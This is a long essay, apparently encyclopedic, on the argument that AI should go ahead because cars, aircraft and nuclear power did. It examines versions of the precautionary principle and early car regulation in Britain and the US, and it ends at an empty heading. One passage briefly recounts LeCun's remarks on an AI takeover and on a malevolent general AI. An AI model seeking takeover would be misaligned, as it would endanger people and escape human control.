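# Do foreseeable risks justify forgoing a transformative technology? The precedents of cars, aircraft and nuclear power

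## What is the argument from cars, aircraft and nuclear power?

The argument from precedent is that a new technology should go ahead because earlier dangerous technologies did and proved worth having. The usual examples are cars, aircraft and nuclear power. Before each came into wide use, informed people could describe ways it would kill. Many countries adopted them anyway, and engineers and governments then made them safer. The argument comes up when somebody proposes to forgo a technology, which means deciding not to develop or use it at all. In recent years, that technology has mostly been artificial intelligence (AI). Such proposals usually rest on a foreseeable risk, meaning a harm that informed people can describe before wide use, whether or not they can put a probability on it. Often they also rest on the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against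 a possible harm before anyone has proven it.

Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar at Yale, used to put the underlying puzzle to first-term students of tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. In a passage from his 1985 book *Ideals, Beliefs, Attitudes, and the Law*, which Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* reprints, an evil deity offers the president of a country a gift that will make life more pleasant. The president may ask for anything, noble or greedy, so long as it does not save lives. In return the deity will pick a thousand young men and women at random each year, and they will die horribly. Almost all the students refuse, and the question itself shocks them. Calabresi then asks how the gift differs from the car, which by his count took some fifty-five thousand lives a year. (That figure fits the early 1970s, the worst years on American roads, better than it fits 1985.)

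The deity's offer separates things that real decisions mix together. The president knows in advance how many people will die, so nobody can plead ignorance later. The victims are chosen at random, so no identifiable person has to be weighed against the gift, and none of them volunteered. The offer specifies that the victims will be young and their deaths horrible, but leaves the student to decide what the gift is. Nate Wittasek's *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning* (2026) takes this imbalance to its limit with a mock prospectus for the car that lists only the harms: 39,254 Americans killed in 2024, including 7,080 pedestrians, about 2.4 million injured that year, and about four million killed since 1899. Wittasek, a fire protection engineer, writes that anyone would turn the invention down, though everyone has already accepted it. He thinks people would also reject flight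 if it were presented this way, since 32 of the first airmail service's roughly 230 pilots were killed.

Refusing the deity's offer while keeping the car looks inconsistent, but the inconsistency does not show which judgment to revise. A student who stands by the refusal can conclude that the car was a terrible bargain, or at least that a country with so many road deaths should do far more about them. People who argue from precedent instead accept the car and conclude that the refusal was too quick, because a list of harms is no basis for judging anything. Calabresi himself seems to have been more interested in how a society lives with such trades. In later work that the Cato Institute discusses, he wrote that tort law does "to some extent" price lives, but in ways that spare people the moral burden of doing it openly.

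A student can also deny that the deity's gift is comparable to cars. The gift must not save lives, while cars carry people to hospital, although Calabresi says he later drops this condition. Drivers accept some of the danger themselves, but this does not apply to pedestrians, who made up almost a fifth of American road deaths in 2024. The most important difference for the modern argument is that the deity demands a fixed number of deaths, whereas better brakes can reduce the number of people cars kill.

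### Zuckerberg, LeCun and Gates

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, gave an early version of the modern argument in a February 2016 interview with the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*. He compared people who worry about AI to someone in the 1800s worrying that planes might one day exist and might crash. He said that people built planes first and dealt with flight safety afterwards, and that they would never have built one if they had put safety first. Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg* reported his general view from the same interview, that machines serve humans by default "unless we really mess something up".

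Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and ran AI research at Facebook, has argued from both cars and aircraft. In a 2016 Facebook post, he wrote that an AI takeover would require a string of stupid engineering mistakes, and compared this to building a car with no safety belts, no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. He tagged the post as not really serious. In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) took the tag to cover only the post's closing proposal, which was to build a narrow AI solely to destroy a malevolent general one.

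By 2023 LeCun was using the turbojet as his example. At a press event in Paris, he compared worrying about AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one (Taylor 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, *Fortune*). He gave a longer version in the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, arguing that nobody would build the first transatlantic jet and fly a thousand people across the ocean in it without testing it first, and that airliners became very safe only through decades of fine tuning. The magazine's editors added a note directly after this answer, saying that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. Any honest statement of the argument should include these deaths, which LeCun left out.

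Bill Gates's post *The risks of AI are real but manageable* (July 2023) argues from the history of cars. The first crash came soon after the first automobiles, Gates wrote, but "we didn't ban cars", and speed limits, safety standards, licences and drunk-driving laws followed instead. He likened the state of AI to the time before speed limits and seat belts. That comparison is somewhat at odds with LeCun's post, which treated missing seat belts as part of a design too foolish for anyone to build, because carmakers did build and sell many cars without them.

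Gates also drew on nuclear history, but he meant weapons, not power stations. *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) highlighted his claim that the non-proliferation regime, despite its faults, had prevented the all-out nuclear war his generation feared. Nuclear power is included among the precedents because officials estimated its accidents on paper while the industry was young, and because some countries adopted it while others refused. Gates's post covered only risks that were already present or close, and set aside AI that could learn any subject or task. By August 2026, in *Guest essay*, he was calling analogies with past innovations misleading.

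### The argument in numbered steps

None of these men set the argument out in full. With the missing parts filled in, it goes like this:

1. Informed people could foresee the serious harms of the earlier technology before it came into wide use.
2. A rule against technologies with foreseeable serious harms would have stopped it.
3. Stopping it would have been a mistake.
4. The new technology resembles the earlier one in the respects that made stopping a mistake.
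5. Therefore it would also be a mistake to stop the new technology because of its foreseeable harms.

If premises 1 to 3 hold for even one technology, they refute a rule that forbids every technology with a foreseeable serious harm, since a rule without exceptions fails if it gives one wrong verdict. This doesn't require comparing the car with AI. But the result is modest, because some foreseeable harms could still be bad enough to justify forgoing a technology. LeCun accepted this at the Paris event, where, according to Taylor, he said, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". Only premise 4 extends the argument from the older technology to AI.

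**Premise 1** needs evidence from dated documents written before the technology spread, such as newspapers, parliamentary debates, engineers' reports and official studies. Later recollections are unreliable because almost any harm looks foreseeable once it has happened. The documents also have to show whether people foresaw only the kind of harm or also its size. The kind is easy to foresee. LeCun told TIME that it takes little skill to imagine hundreds of ways a turbojet could blow up or fail. An American who read about the country's first car death in 1899 could have predicted that more would follow, but predicting four million would have been much harder.

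Economists, following Frank Knight, mark a related distinction. They speak of risk where people know the odds and of uncertainty where they do not. American road deaths are now a risk in this narrow sense. With 39,254 deaths in 2024 among about 340 million people, the average person's chance of dying on the road that year was roughly 1 in 8,700, and an insurer can expect the next year to look much the same. The first buyers of cars faced uncertainty, because no one had a record from which to work out such a number. (The phrase "foreseeable risk" is looser than Knight's usage and covers both situations.)

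The deity states the number of deaths in advance, and the students accept or refuse. No one ever asked the American public whether the car was worth four million lives. People could see what kind of danger cars posed but had no good way of knowing how many deaths cars would eventually cause, and they went on accepting the danger year by year as the toll grew. So the claim that society once took the deity's bargain, and was right to, describes a decision that nobody made. Defending that version of the argument would require finding early forecasts close to the real toll and showing that the public went ahead despite them.

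Assessing **premise 2** requires a rule with definite wording. "Safety first", the attitude Zuckerberg had in mind, could mean that nobody may build a plane until somebody proves that planes are safe, which would probably have kept the first ones on the ground. It could also mean that builders should test a plane before they sell tickets for it, which would not have stopped aviation. The useful evidence comes from rules that people proposed at the time and from places that adopted strict ones, where one can check whether the technology stopped or only arrived late.

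**Premise 3** compares the actual world with one that nobody has seen. Deaths per mile travelled, or per unit of electricity, are partial evidence if one compares them with the rates for whatever people would have used instead (horses and trains, or coal). Countries and towns that refused the technology provide more evidence. The approval of people now living is also evidence, but weaker than it seems, because they have arranged their homes and jobs around the car and the victims have no say. Even if aircraft were clearly worth having, it would not follow that the thousands of passengers in the TIME editors' note had to die for aviation to develop.

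**Premise 4** has no definite content until someone specifies how the technologies are supposed to be alike. Wittasek mentions a 1977 runway collision that killed 583 people, but everyone else was still alive to work out what had gone wrong. LeCun's decades of fine tuning depended on crashes that left people able to learn from them. One would therefore want to know how bad the new technology's worst failure could be, whether anyone could put it right afterwards, and whether the technology spreads faster than people learn from its accidents.

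Wittasek also found no maker of cars, aircraft, electric lights, boilers or elevators that began by warning the public about its own product. In May 2023, however, the heads of three of the largest AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This difference counts against premise 4 only if those executives had good grounds for what they signed, and Wittasek says he cannot judge whether they did.

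### Do not ban, do not delay, do not regulate in advance

People have used the precedents of cars, aircraft and nuclear power to support three separate conclusions: that nobody should ban a new technology, that nobody should delay it, and that governments should not regulate it before its harms appear. In 2023 Gates accepted the first two and rejected the third. He opposed even a temporary halt because, he argued, cybercriminals would not observe it, but he wanted new laws, more expertise in government and perhaps a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

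LeCun's position in the same year is less clear. He told the Paris audience that it would be a mistake to keep research "under lock and key". Gizmodo reported that he likened regulating AI at that stage to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. But according to a BBC report carried by 21st Century Chronicle, he said that he was not against regulation and that each application should have its own rules, with one set for AI in cars and another for AI that scans medical images. These remarks are consistent if he objected to rules on research but accepted rules on products.

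The three conclusions, against banning, regulating and delaying a technology, need different evidence. Gates's account of the history of cars is evidence against a ban, but hardly against regulation, because nearly everything he lists that people did instead is a law. He describes the crash coming first and the rules afterwards, but gives no reason to think that was the best order. The case against delay requires comparing the number of people who would have gone without the benefits during the wait with the number a slower start would have saved, which none of the three men attempted.

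In April 2023, LeCun and Elon Musk argued on Twitter about regulating in advance, Benzinga reported. LeCun asked why AI engineers should be more scared of AI than aircraft engineers were of flying. Musk, who had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, replied that planes crashed frequently until the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration to keep manufacturers and airlines from cutting corners. LeCun answered that this had taken fifty years. Neither doubted that flying had become safe, and LeCun didn't dispute the regulator's role in that, only how early a regulator is needed.

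## What does the precautionary principle forbid?

Sara Cuccio, a research intern at the American Council on Science and Health, wrote in an undated article that nobody would have developed cars or air travel if the precautionary principle had been in force a century earlier. This is premise 2 of the argument from precedent, with the precautionary principle as the rule. Cuccio quotes the wording that 178 countries signed in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, which could hardly have prevented the development of cars, although some other rules with the same name could have.

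In *Who's Afraid of the Precautionary Principle?*, the environmental lawyer Robert Percival (2006) distinguishes versions of the principle using four questions from the philosopher Per Sandin: what kind of harm the version covers, how much evidence triggers it, which measures it concerns, and whether it requires those measures or only allows them. Most of the disputes are about a fifth question, who has to prove what.

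### From Vorsorge to the European guidelines

*Vorsorge* is a German word for foresight and care, with an overtone of good housekeeping. Percival traces its use in law to the 1970s, when German legislators were trying to stop air pollution from damaging forests. In 1984 the Interior Ministry explained that it meant avoiding damage in advance, looking for dangers early, developing cleaner processes throughout industry, and acting before scientists had reached a firm conclusion. O'Riordan and Cameron (1994), in *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle*, describe it as a licence for the state to intervene widely in the name of good government. They worry that a formal duty of care, combined with strict liability for damage nobody could have anticipated, might stifle invention, though they think it might also encourage invention.

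*Precautionary principle* (2021), from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, gives the current legal reading. Plausible or serious signs of an environmental risk are enough for the state to act. The response must be proportionate and can range from gathering information to a ban. The law can also require whoever is causing the concern to refute the evidence for it.

The agency separates precaution from an older duty that it calls danger prevention. The state must prevent damage that is foreseeable with reasonable probability, and it needs no special principle to do so. Precaution covers cases where people don't yet know how likely or how large the damage is, or what would cause it. The argument from precedent, however, is mostly about harms that people could foresee, such as fast, heavy vehicles killing pedestrians.

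Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) forbids governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". According to Percival, the American delegation insisted on the word "cost-effective". The principle does not mention the burden of proof, so it stays where it was, usually with whoever wants the measure. Nor does the principle require any particular measure. A government that delays for another reason, such as expense, has not broken the rule.

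In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American advocacy group, brought 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists to Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The statement they agreed on, which appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), is much stricter than Rio. It covers any threat of harm to human health or the environment, serious or not, and has no condition about cost. It calls for precautionary measures even if scientists have not fully established some of the causes and effects, and it places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity.

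What the principle forbids depends on what the proponent must prove, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). The organisers gave two answers. When they announced the statement, they wrote that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". Two months later, in the fact sheet *The Precautionary Principle* (1998), Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues asked proponents to show that a technology was "safe or necessary" and that no better alternative existed. The two tests can give opposite results for something like surgery, which is not harmless but is often necessary.

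The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is longer and milder. The Commission wanted, among other things, to stop governments from using precaution to disguise protectionism. Officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect on the environment or on human, animal or plant health. Scientists then evaluate it as completely as they can. If the result is still too uncertain, and the effect might exceed the level of risk the European Union has chosen to accept, politicians decide what to do. They may choose to do nothing, fund research or warn the public.

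If they act, the measure has to be proportionate, non-discriminatory, consistent with what governments already do in comparable fields, and open to revision as evidence comes in. They also have to examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, giving health more weight than money. The Commission allowed for total bans, reasoning that sometimes nothing else will work. Makers of drugs, pesticides and food additives already had to show that their products were safe before selling them. The Commission was willing to extend this burden of proof to other products case by case, but refused to make it a general rule.

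### The car in 1900

Suppose an official in 1900 has to decide whether to allow cars. She knows that they can kill people, but not how many they will kill over the next century. Horses and trains already kill people, so banning cars would not make her streets safe.

The table applies the versions above to her decision. It also includes the United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which, as Sunstein quotes it, activities "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects, and four versions that Sunstein takes from the law professor Richard Stewart.

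| Version | Result | What the official would do |
|---|---|---|
| German Vorsorge | Regulates | Require sound brakes, lamps and careful driving, and consider a ban only if nothing milder was proportionate |
| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Bans, if one extends it from nature to streets | Wait until somebody understood the effects of mass motoring |
| Rio, Principle 15 | Silent on crashes | Stop treating doubt about exhaust fumes as a reason to delay cheap measures |
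| Wingspread statement alone | Regulates | Take some precaution, such as a speed limit, and ask makers for a proof of unstated content |
| Wingspread, with proof of harmlessness | Bans | Refuse, since no maker could offer the proof |
| Wingspread, with proof of safety or necessity | Probably bans private motoring | Perhaps allow ambulances and fire engines |
| European Commission | Regulates | Set limits comparable to those on horses and trains, and tighten them as deaths mount |
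| Stewart: uncertainty must not block regulation | Silent | Regulate or not, as she likes |
| Stewart: margin of safety | Regulates, very severely | Hold cars below any speed at which they hurt people |
| Stewart: best available technology | Regulates | Require the best brakes and steering anyone makes |
| Stewart: prohibition until proof of no appreciable risk | Bans | Refuse |

Cuccio's claim therefore holds for versions of the principle that require proof of safety before an activity begins, but not for the Rio version she quotes. Rio is about the environment, and it applies only when there is doubt about whether a harm is real, which there wasn't for collisions.

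Some of these results are less certain than they look in a table. A margin of safety counts as regulation, but a car limited to walking pace loses most of its usefulness. The Commission's guidelines would usually lead to speed limits and licences, because officials should look for less restrictive measures that give equivalent protection. However, the level of protection is a political choice. If the official's government had decided that cars must never kill more people than horses did, and speed limits could not achieve that, she might have concluded that a ban was the only option.

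What the principle forbids also depends heavily on whether makers may run tests. The Wingspread fact sheet cites drug approval as an example of good precaution, and the Commission notes that regulators can make exceptions for test purposes even where they treat a substance as hazardous until somebody proves otherwise. Tests can go badly. *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (Peterson, 2007) opens with a London drug trial of March 2006 in which six healthy volunteers became critically ill. But a rule that required proof of safety and also forbade such trials could never approve anything, because nobody could obtain the proof. With an exception for tests, even a fairly strict rule would have let the first aviators fly, since they bore most of the danger themselves.

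### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts the weak versions as a truism, though a useful one, since nearly a fifth of Americans had told pollsters that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. He objects to a rule that requires regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He argues that this rule leads to no decision at all, because every option carries some risk of the kind that the rule forbids.

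If the official of 1900 allows cars, they will run people over. If she bans them, horses will keep kicking and trampling people, and doctors will keep reaching some patients too late. If she allows cars only at walking pace, there will be some of both kinds of harm. A rule against plausible risks to health forbids all three options and doesn't help her choose the least bad. Frank Cross, another legal critic whom Percival quotes, similarly applied the burden of proof to regulation. Whoever proposes a safety regulation would have to prove that the regulation itself could do no harm, which hardly anyone could do.

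Yet many people find the strong principle helpful, which Sunstein argues is possible only because they overlook some of the risks. People mind losses more than they value equal gains, so a new danger weighs more than a benefit they have never had. Many also believe that nature is basically kind, so trouble seems to come from human inventions. Vivid dangers such as air crashes come to mind more readily than dull ones such as heat waves. People who fix on a terrible outcome may forget to ask how likely it is. People also often look at one problem at a time and miss a regulation's effects elsewhere. Sunstein calls this error system neglect and considers it the most common. Wittasek deliberately produces it with a prospectus for the car that lists only the harms.

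If Sunstein is right that people weigh losses more heavily than forgone gains, people in 1900 would have been biased against the car, because the deaths would have felt like a loss and going without the convenience only like a forgone gain. People today would be biased in its favour, because giving it up would now feel like a loss. Their approval of the car would therefore not be a neutral test of whether accepting it was right, which is a problem for the argument from precedent.

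Other legal scholars think people's biases strengthen the case for precaution. David Dana, whose argument Percival summarises, observes that the costs of a regulation are immediate and definite while its benefits are distant and uncertain, so people will tend to regulate too little unless some principle counteracts this. Sunstein granted that this was "not implausible", but replied that people are just as short-sighted about the risks that precautions create. The disagreement is hard to resolve without evidence about which bias is stronger in a given case. Regulation can also have beneficial side effects as well as harmful ones. Percival cites a finding by Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz that limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which were meant to clean the air, also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide.

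Sunstein's objection is strongest against a rule with a very low threshold. A rule triggered by any plausible death would forbid every transport policy, while one triggered only by a catastrophe would allow many policies and so can be used to distinguish between options. Sunstein later accepted something close to the precautionary principle for catastrophic risks that nobody can sensibly weigh against benefits.

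### Is the strong version a straw man?

Percival thinks most critics attack a principle that hardly anyone holds. The widely accepted version is Rio's, and the critics concede that they don't object to it. He quotes the legal scholar John Applegate, who complains that opponents caricature the principle as an order to ban or forgo technologies when "none of the texts speaks in such absolute terms". In *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, Applegate writes that governments should restrict activities with uncertain but potentially serious effects until they have largely resolved the uncertainty. This does require governments to act, but a restriction can be much less severe than a ban.

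The record of regulation gives Percival some support. He finds that American regulators rarely acted on chemicals until the damage was plain, as with lead and asbestos, and that the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer was unusual in responding to a theory before anyone had detected harm to health. He also cites a comparison of Europe and the United States, which found that Europe was not stricter overall, although it had embraced the principle and the United States had not. Europeans were more cautious about hormones in beef and genetically modified food, while Americans were more cautious about diesel exhaust, tobacco and mad cow disease in donated blood. If adopting the principle forced governments to prohibit whatever they were unsure about, we would expect Europe to have been stricter overall.

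Percival is right about most of the law but too generous to some of the campaigners, because the strong version did have supporters. Sunstein quotes 2002 testimony on human cloning in which Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, told a Senate subcommittee that the principle required preventing risky activities until scientific evidence showed that the damage would not occur. Delegates at a European conference on the seas had declared that if the worst case was serious enough, a small doubt about safety was sufficient to stop an activity. The World Charter for Nature is also hard to reconcile with Applegate's "none".

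His defence also limits what the principle can do. If the principle only rules out one bad excuse, it cannot determine how cautious a government should be, and Percival agrees that legislatures should decide this. For a technology with large benefits and bounded harms, his principle requires people to take the harms seriously before they are fully proven, but it does not settle what to do about them. The history of the car is no evidence against such a principle, because the principle would not have required anyone to forgo the car. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist who generally preferred coping with harms to predicting them, dismissed the principle as "a marvelous piece of rhetoric", and on Percival's reading it does at least offer little guidance for decisions.

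### Gardiner and Steel

According to Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2019), some philosophers, including Stephen Gardiner and Daniel Steel, read the principle as a rule that can override ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Gardiner's 2006 proposal starts from a rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The rule fails as a general guide to life, because anyone who followed it would never cross a road to collect a prize. Gardiner took from the philosopher John Rawls three conditions under which it might still be reasonable: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, which excludes far-fetched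 disasters.

The official of 1900 meets the condition about probabilities. Whether she meets the one about gains is a harder question than it looks. Few people owned cars then, and she might honestly have judged that the public would lose little by going without. To see that the gains were large, she would have had to foresee the uses of the car as well as its dangers. The condition about unacceptable outcomes is clearer. Even millions of deaths, spread over a century, would not destroy a country, and a government could reduce them partway through. So Gardiner's rule does not apply to the car, and the official has to go back to ordinary weighing. The same holds for any technology whose benefits people value highly and whose harms have a limit that society can bear. (Nassim Taleb and his colleagues confine the principle to risks of total ruin, which would exclude the car even more plainly.)

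Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* defends a reasonable use of the principle, according to Boyer-Kassem's review, *Le principe de précaution est-il bien raisonnable ?* (2016). Steel requires precautions to be proportionate, which involves two demands. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not recommend a precaution that the same version would also forbid. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that meet this condition. Applying these demands first requires deciding how severe the harm must be, and how strong the evidence for it, to justify a precaution.

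Steel's test of consistency deals fairly directly with Sunstein's paralysis. Suppose the official adopts a rule against anything that could plausibly cause some deaths. The rule forbids cars, but it also forbids banning them, since patients will die waiting for a doctor in a horse-drawn carriage. Steel would say that she can't use this rule to justify the ban, and should look for a version that doesn't also forbid what it recommends. If she raises the threshold to catastrophe, the rule no longer forbids doing without cars, and a ban passes the test. But if road deaths on a large scale count as a catastrophe and strict limits would prevent it, then limits pass too, and they cost less. The ban is therefore justified only where no milder measure would be enough.

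The students in Calabresi's class were looking for a reason to refuse the evil deity's gift but keep the car, and Steel's demands provide one. The gift must not save lives, so refusing it kills nobody, and the only way to limit the harm is to refuse the gift. A technology with large benefits and bounded harms will usually be more like the car, particularly if its benefits include preventing deaths.

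### Peterson's proof

The philosopher Martin Peterson, who wrote about the London drug trial, argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a rule for choosing between actions. He started with a version so modest that every supporter ought to accept it, and argued that even that version conflicts with other requirements of sensible choice.

One of Peterson's versions says that people should prefer the act that is less likely to end in catastrophe, and that two acts are equally good if they are equally likely to end in catastrophe. Suppose two plans for introducing cars carry the same chance of catastrophe. If no catastrophe happens, either plan could turn out well or very well, but one is more likely to turn out very well. Peterson's version implies that the plans are equally good, which contradicts a requirement he calls covariance. Covariance says that a worse outcome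 should be less likely, other things being equal, so it implies that the plan with the better prospects is better. The philosopher Rush Stewart (2025) shows in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that these two assumptions are enough to produce the contradiction, without the others that Peterson used. He also notes that a supporter of precaution might reject the claim that equally dangerous plans are equally good, and let something else, such as the benefits, decide between them.

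Peterson's more refined version has no rule about ties. Under it, one should prefer the act with the lower chance of catastrophe, provided that the catastrophes are equally bad and their chances are not negligible and differ by enough. To derive a contradiction, Peterson adds what he calls an Archimedean condition, under which some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome can exactly make up for a lower chance of the best benefits. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, illustrates this with a gamble that pays 10, 5, −5 or −10, each with probability 0.25. If the probability of each extreme result falls to 0.15 and that of each middle one rises to 0.35, the gambler has less chance of both the best prize and the worst loss, but the average payoff is still zero.

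Roughly, the Archimedean condition says that a large enough benefit can justify a risk of catastrophe, whereas under the precautionary rule no benefit can do so once the difference in risk between two options is large enough. Peterson proved that the two are inconsistent, assuming that people can rank all their options and never prefer an option that does no better than its rival whatever happens. A person who keeps the Archimedean condition must therefore give up the precautionary rule, and can then let the large benefits of a technology outweigh its bounded harms. The proof doesn't establish how large the benefits must be, so it doesn't show that the car was worth it.

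Boyer-Kassem accepts that the proof is valid but disputes its assumptions. Peterson assumes that the decision-maker can list all the possible outcomes, whereas many writers consider precaution most important when nobody can. One of their examples is the damage that refrigerants did to the ozone layer. An official listing the risks of cars in 1900 would have included crashes, but probably not climate change. Boyer-Kassem also denies that Peterson's modest rule captures what supporters mean, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. The rule could therefore rank an act with four separate 15% chances of disaster above an act with one 20% chance.

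His objection to the Archimedean condition is more fundamental. He argues that calling an outcome fatal means no amount of ordinary benefit can compensate for it, so supporters of the principle have no reason to accept a condition that allows such trade-offs. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that he could answer every objection, and Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, stood by them. Rush Stewart has since extended Peterson's results to cases where people cannot compare all the values or all the likelihoods involved, so it is harder for supporters to avoid the results by pointing to such cases. His mathematics still requires a list of outcomes, though the list may be rough and provisional.

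For the car, it is hard to decide where to draw the line between fatal outcomes and the rest. In explaining Peterson's notation, Boyer-Kassem gives the example of a fatal outcome in which a pesticide improves crops but kills 1,000 people a year in the Netherlands. Cars kill about 39,000 people a year in the United States, which has roughly nineteen times the population. For a country the size of the Netherlands, that would be about 2,000 deaths a year, twice the pesticide's toll. If no benefit can compensate for the pesticide's deaths, it is hard to see how the car could be acceptable, however useful it is. Anyone who accepts the car but still believes that some harms outweigh any benefit would have to draw the line well above the road toll.

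## What did early critics fear about cars, and what happened?

British politicians argued about the dangers of self-propelled road vehicles more than thirty years before petrol cars reached Britain. Their debates help test premise 1 of the argument from precedent, that informed people could foresee the harm.

### Britain's Locomotive Acts

In July 1861 the Earl of Eglinton warned the House of Lords that steam engines on ordinary roads would frighten horses and so endanger human life, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The engines hauled boilers and coal, and the bill under discussion was mainly about tolls, which could make the engines more expensive than horses. Near Manchester, an engine carried coal seven miles for 2 shillings a ton, against 3s 6d by horse, but the tolls were 4 shillings a ton for the engine and threepence-halfpenny for horses. The bill also let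 the Home Secretary prohibit any engine that local authorities reported as dangerous. The Duke of Montrose doubted that engines would ever come into general use, but the preamble to the *Locomotive Act 1861* described their use as "likely to become common".

The Earl of Hardwicke presented the second Act, the "red flag" law of 1865, as a help to hauling by engine, though people often cite it as a case of precaution smothering an invention. He told the Lords that local authorities had appealed to the Home Secretary so often that the 1861 power had "almost entirely put a stop to" such hauling (Hansard). His bill replaced that power with fixed rules: speed limits of four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, down from ten and five, and a crew of three, one of whom walked ahead to warn people. The Earl of Carnarvon objected that this removed valuable safeguards. The engines could weigh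 14 tons and measure nine feet across, so walking pace was less absurd for them than it later became for cars.

There was already evidence that the fear about horses was exaggerated. According to Hansard, an MP told the Commons in April 1865 that engines had used the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years without an accident, and that horses soon got used to them. Some of those years came before any national speed limit. The Earl of Caithness had driven an engine 160 miles across the north of Scotland without frightening a single horse, though he admitted to frightening many people. The fear about horses looks like a false alarm, meaning a warning of serious harm that did not happen and would not have happened even without precautions. But complaints that the engines were ugly, damaged roads and might scare horses were still common in 1877, according to Hansard.

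By 1896 the old rules covered vehicles that nobody had in mind when the rules were written. The courts had applied them even to a motor tricycle, which legally needed three attendants, one of them on foot with a flag. Lord Harris, who introduced a bill to exempt light vehicles, admitted that the government was legislating "somewhat in the dark", since Britain had no experience of them (Hansard). In the Commons debate, most objections concerned damage to roads and who would pay for it (Hansard). One Irish member feared for horse breeding, and another passed on a London cabman's plea against "those blessed autos". A few speakers wanted a speed limit to protect the public. Nobody in the main debate in either House estimated how many people the new vehicles would kill.

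The UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* became law on 14 August, with a limit of 14 miles an hour that officials could lower. Three days later, a car giving demonstration rides at Crystal Palace in London hit and killed Bridget Driscoll, who was about 44. (Mary Ward had died in 1869 after falling from a steam carriage.) Guinness World Records' *First person killed by a car* puts the car's speed at 4 miles an hour. According to RoadPeace, a charity for crash victims, the driver had three weeks' experience and had apparently altered the belt to make the car go twice as fast as intended. The jury returned a verdict of accidental death. The coroner reportedly said that it must never happen again, though accounts differ on his words.

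### American streets and the Cincinnati vote

On 13 September 1899 an electric taxi in Manhattan struck Henry Bliss as he stepped off a trolley car, and he died the next day. An Illinois newspaper wrote of the automobile, "It is now an engine of death." Streetsblog New York City's *The Car Stole Our Bliss* (2024) treats this as prescient, and the newspaper was right about the kind of harm. But it didn't predict how many people cars would kill, and American firms built only about 2,500 cars that year. Cars killed more than 100 pedestrians in New York in 1910 and 221 in 1912, according to Smithsonian magazine's *On This Day in 1899, a Car Fatally Struck a Pedestrian*.

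By the 1920s, critics could point to harm that cars had already done. According to the historian Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007), probably well over 210,000 Americans died in traffic between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the decade before, and about three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians. City people then regarded the street as a public space, where children could play and anyone could cross anywhere, and they blamed cars for the deaths. During "safety weeks", parade floats showed cars as demons and posters showed mothers holding dead children.

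Most of these critics wanted cars to go slower, and few wanted to forgo them. Drivers ignored speed limits, which in 1906 were typically ten miles an hour in cities. Some people therefore proposed governors, devices that would physically prevent a car from exceeding a set speed. In one survey of police chiefs, 318 favoured requiring governors and 161 opposed it. The limits the chiefs suggested averaged about 35 miles an hour.

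In 1923 some 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for an ordinance requiring every car in the city to have a governor, a device that would limit its speed to 25 miles per hour. Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* describes the campaign. A businessman who had once hit a four-year-old boy while driving paid its budget of $1,392.66. Opponents raised $7,365.50 and had the support of the Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council. They predicted falling property values, soaring insurance rates and national ridicule. They also pointed out that a driver could defeat a governor by coasting downhill in neutral. The ordinance lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012, so most of the people who signed did not vote for it. Cars killed 103 people in the city that year, 157 in 1929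 and 201 in 1934.

The vote alarmed the car industry even though the industry won. Norton argues that motor clubs and dealers concluded they had to change what people thought a street was for. They popularised the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for a country bumpkin. Boy Scouts handed out cards to people who crossed in the wrong place, and in one New York parade a slow Model T repeatedly bumped a clown. By 1930 most people accepted, some grudgingly, that streets were mainly for motor traffic.

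### How many people have cars killed?

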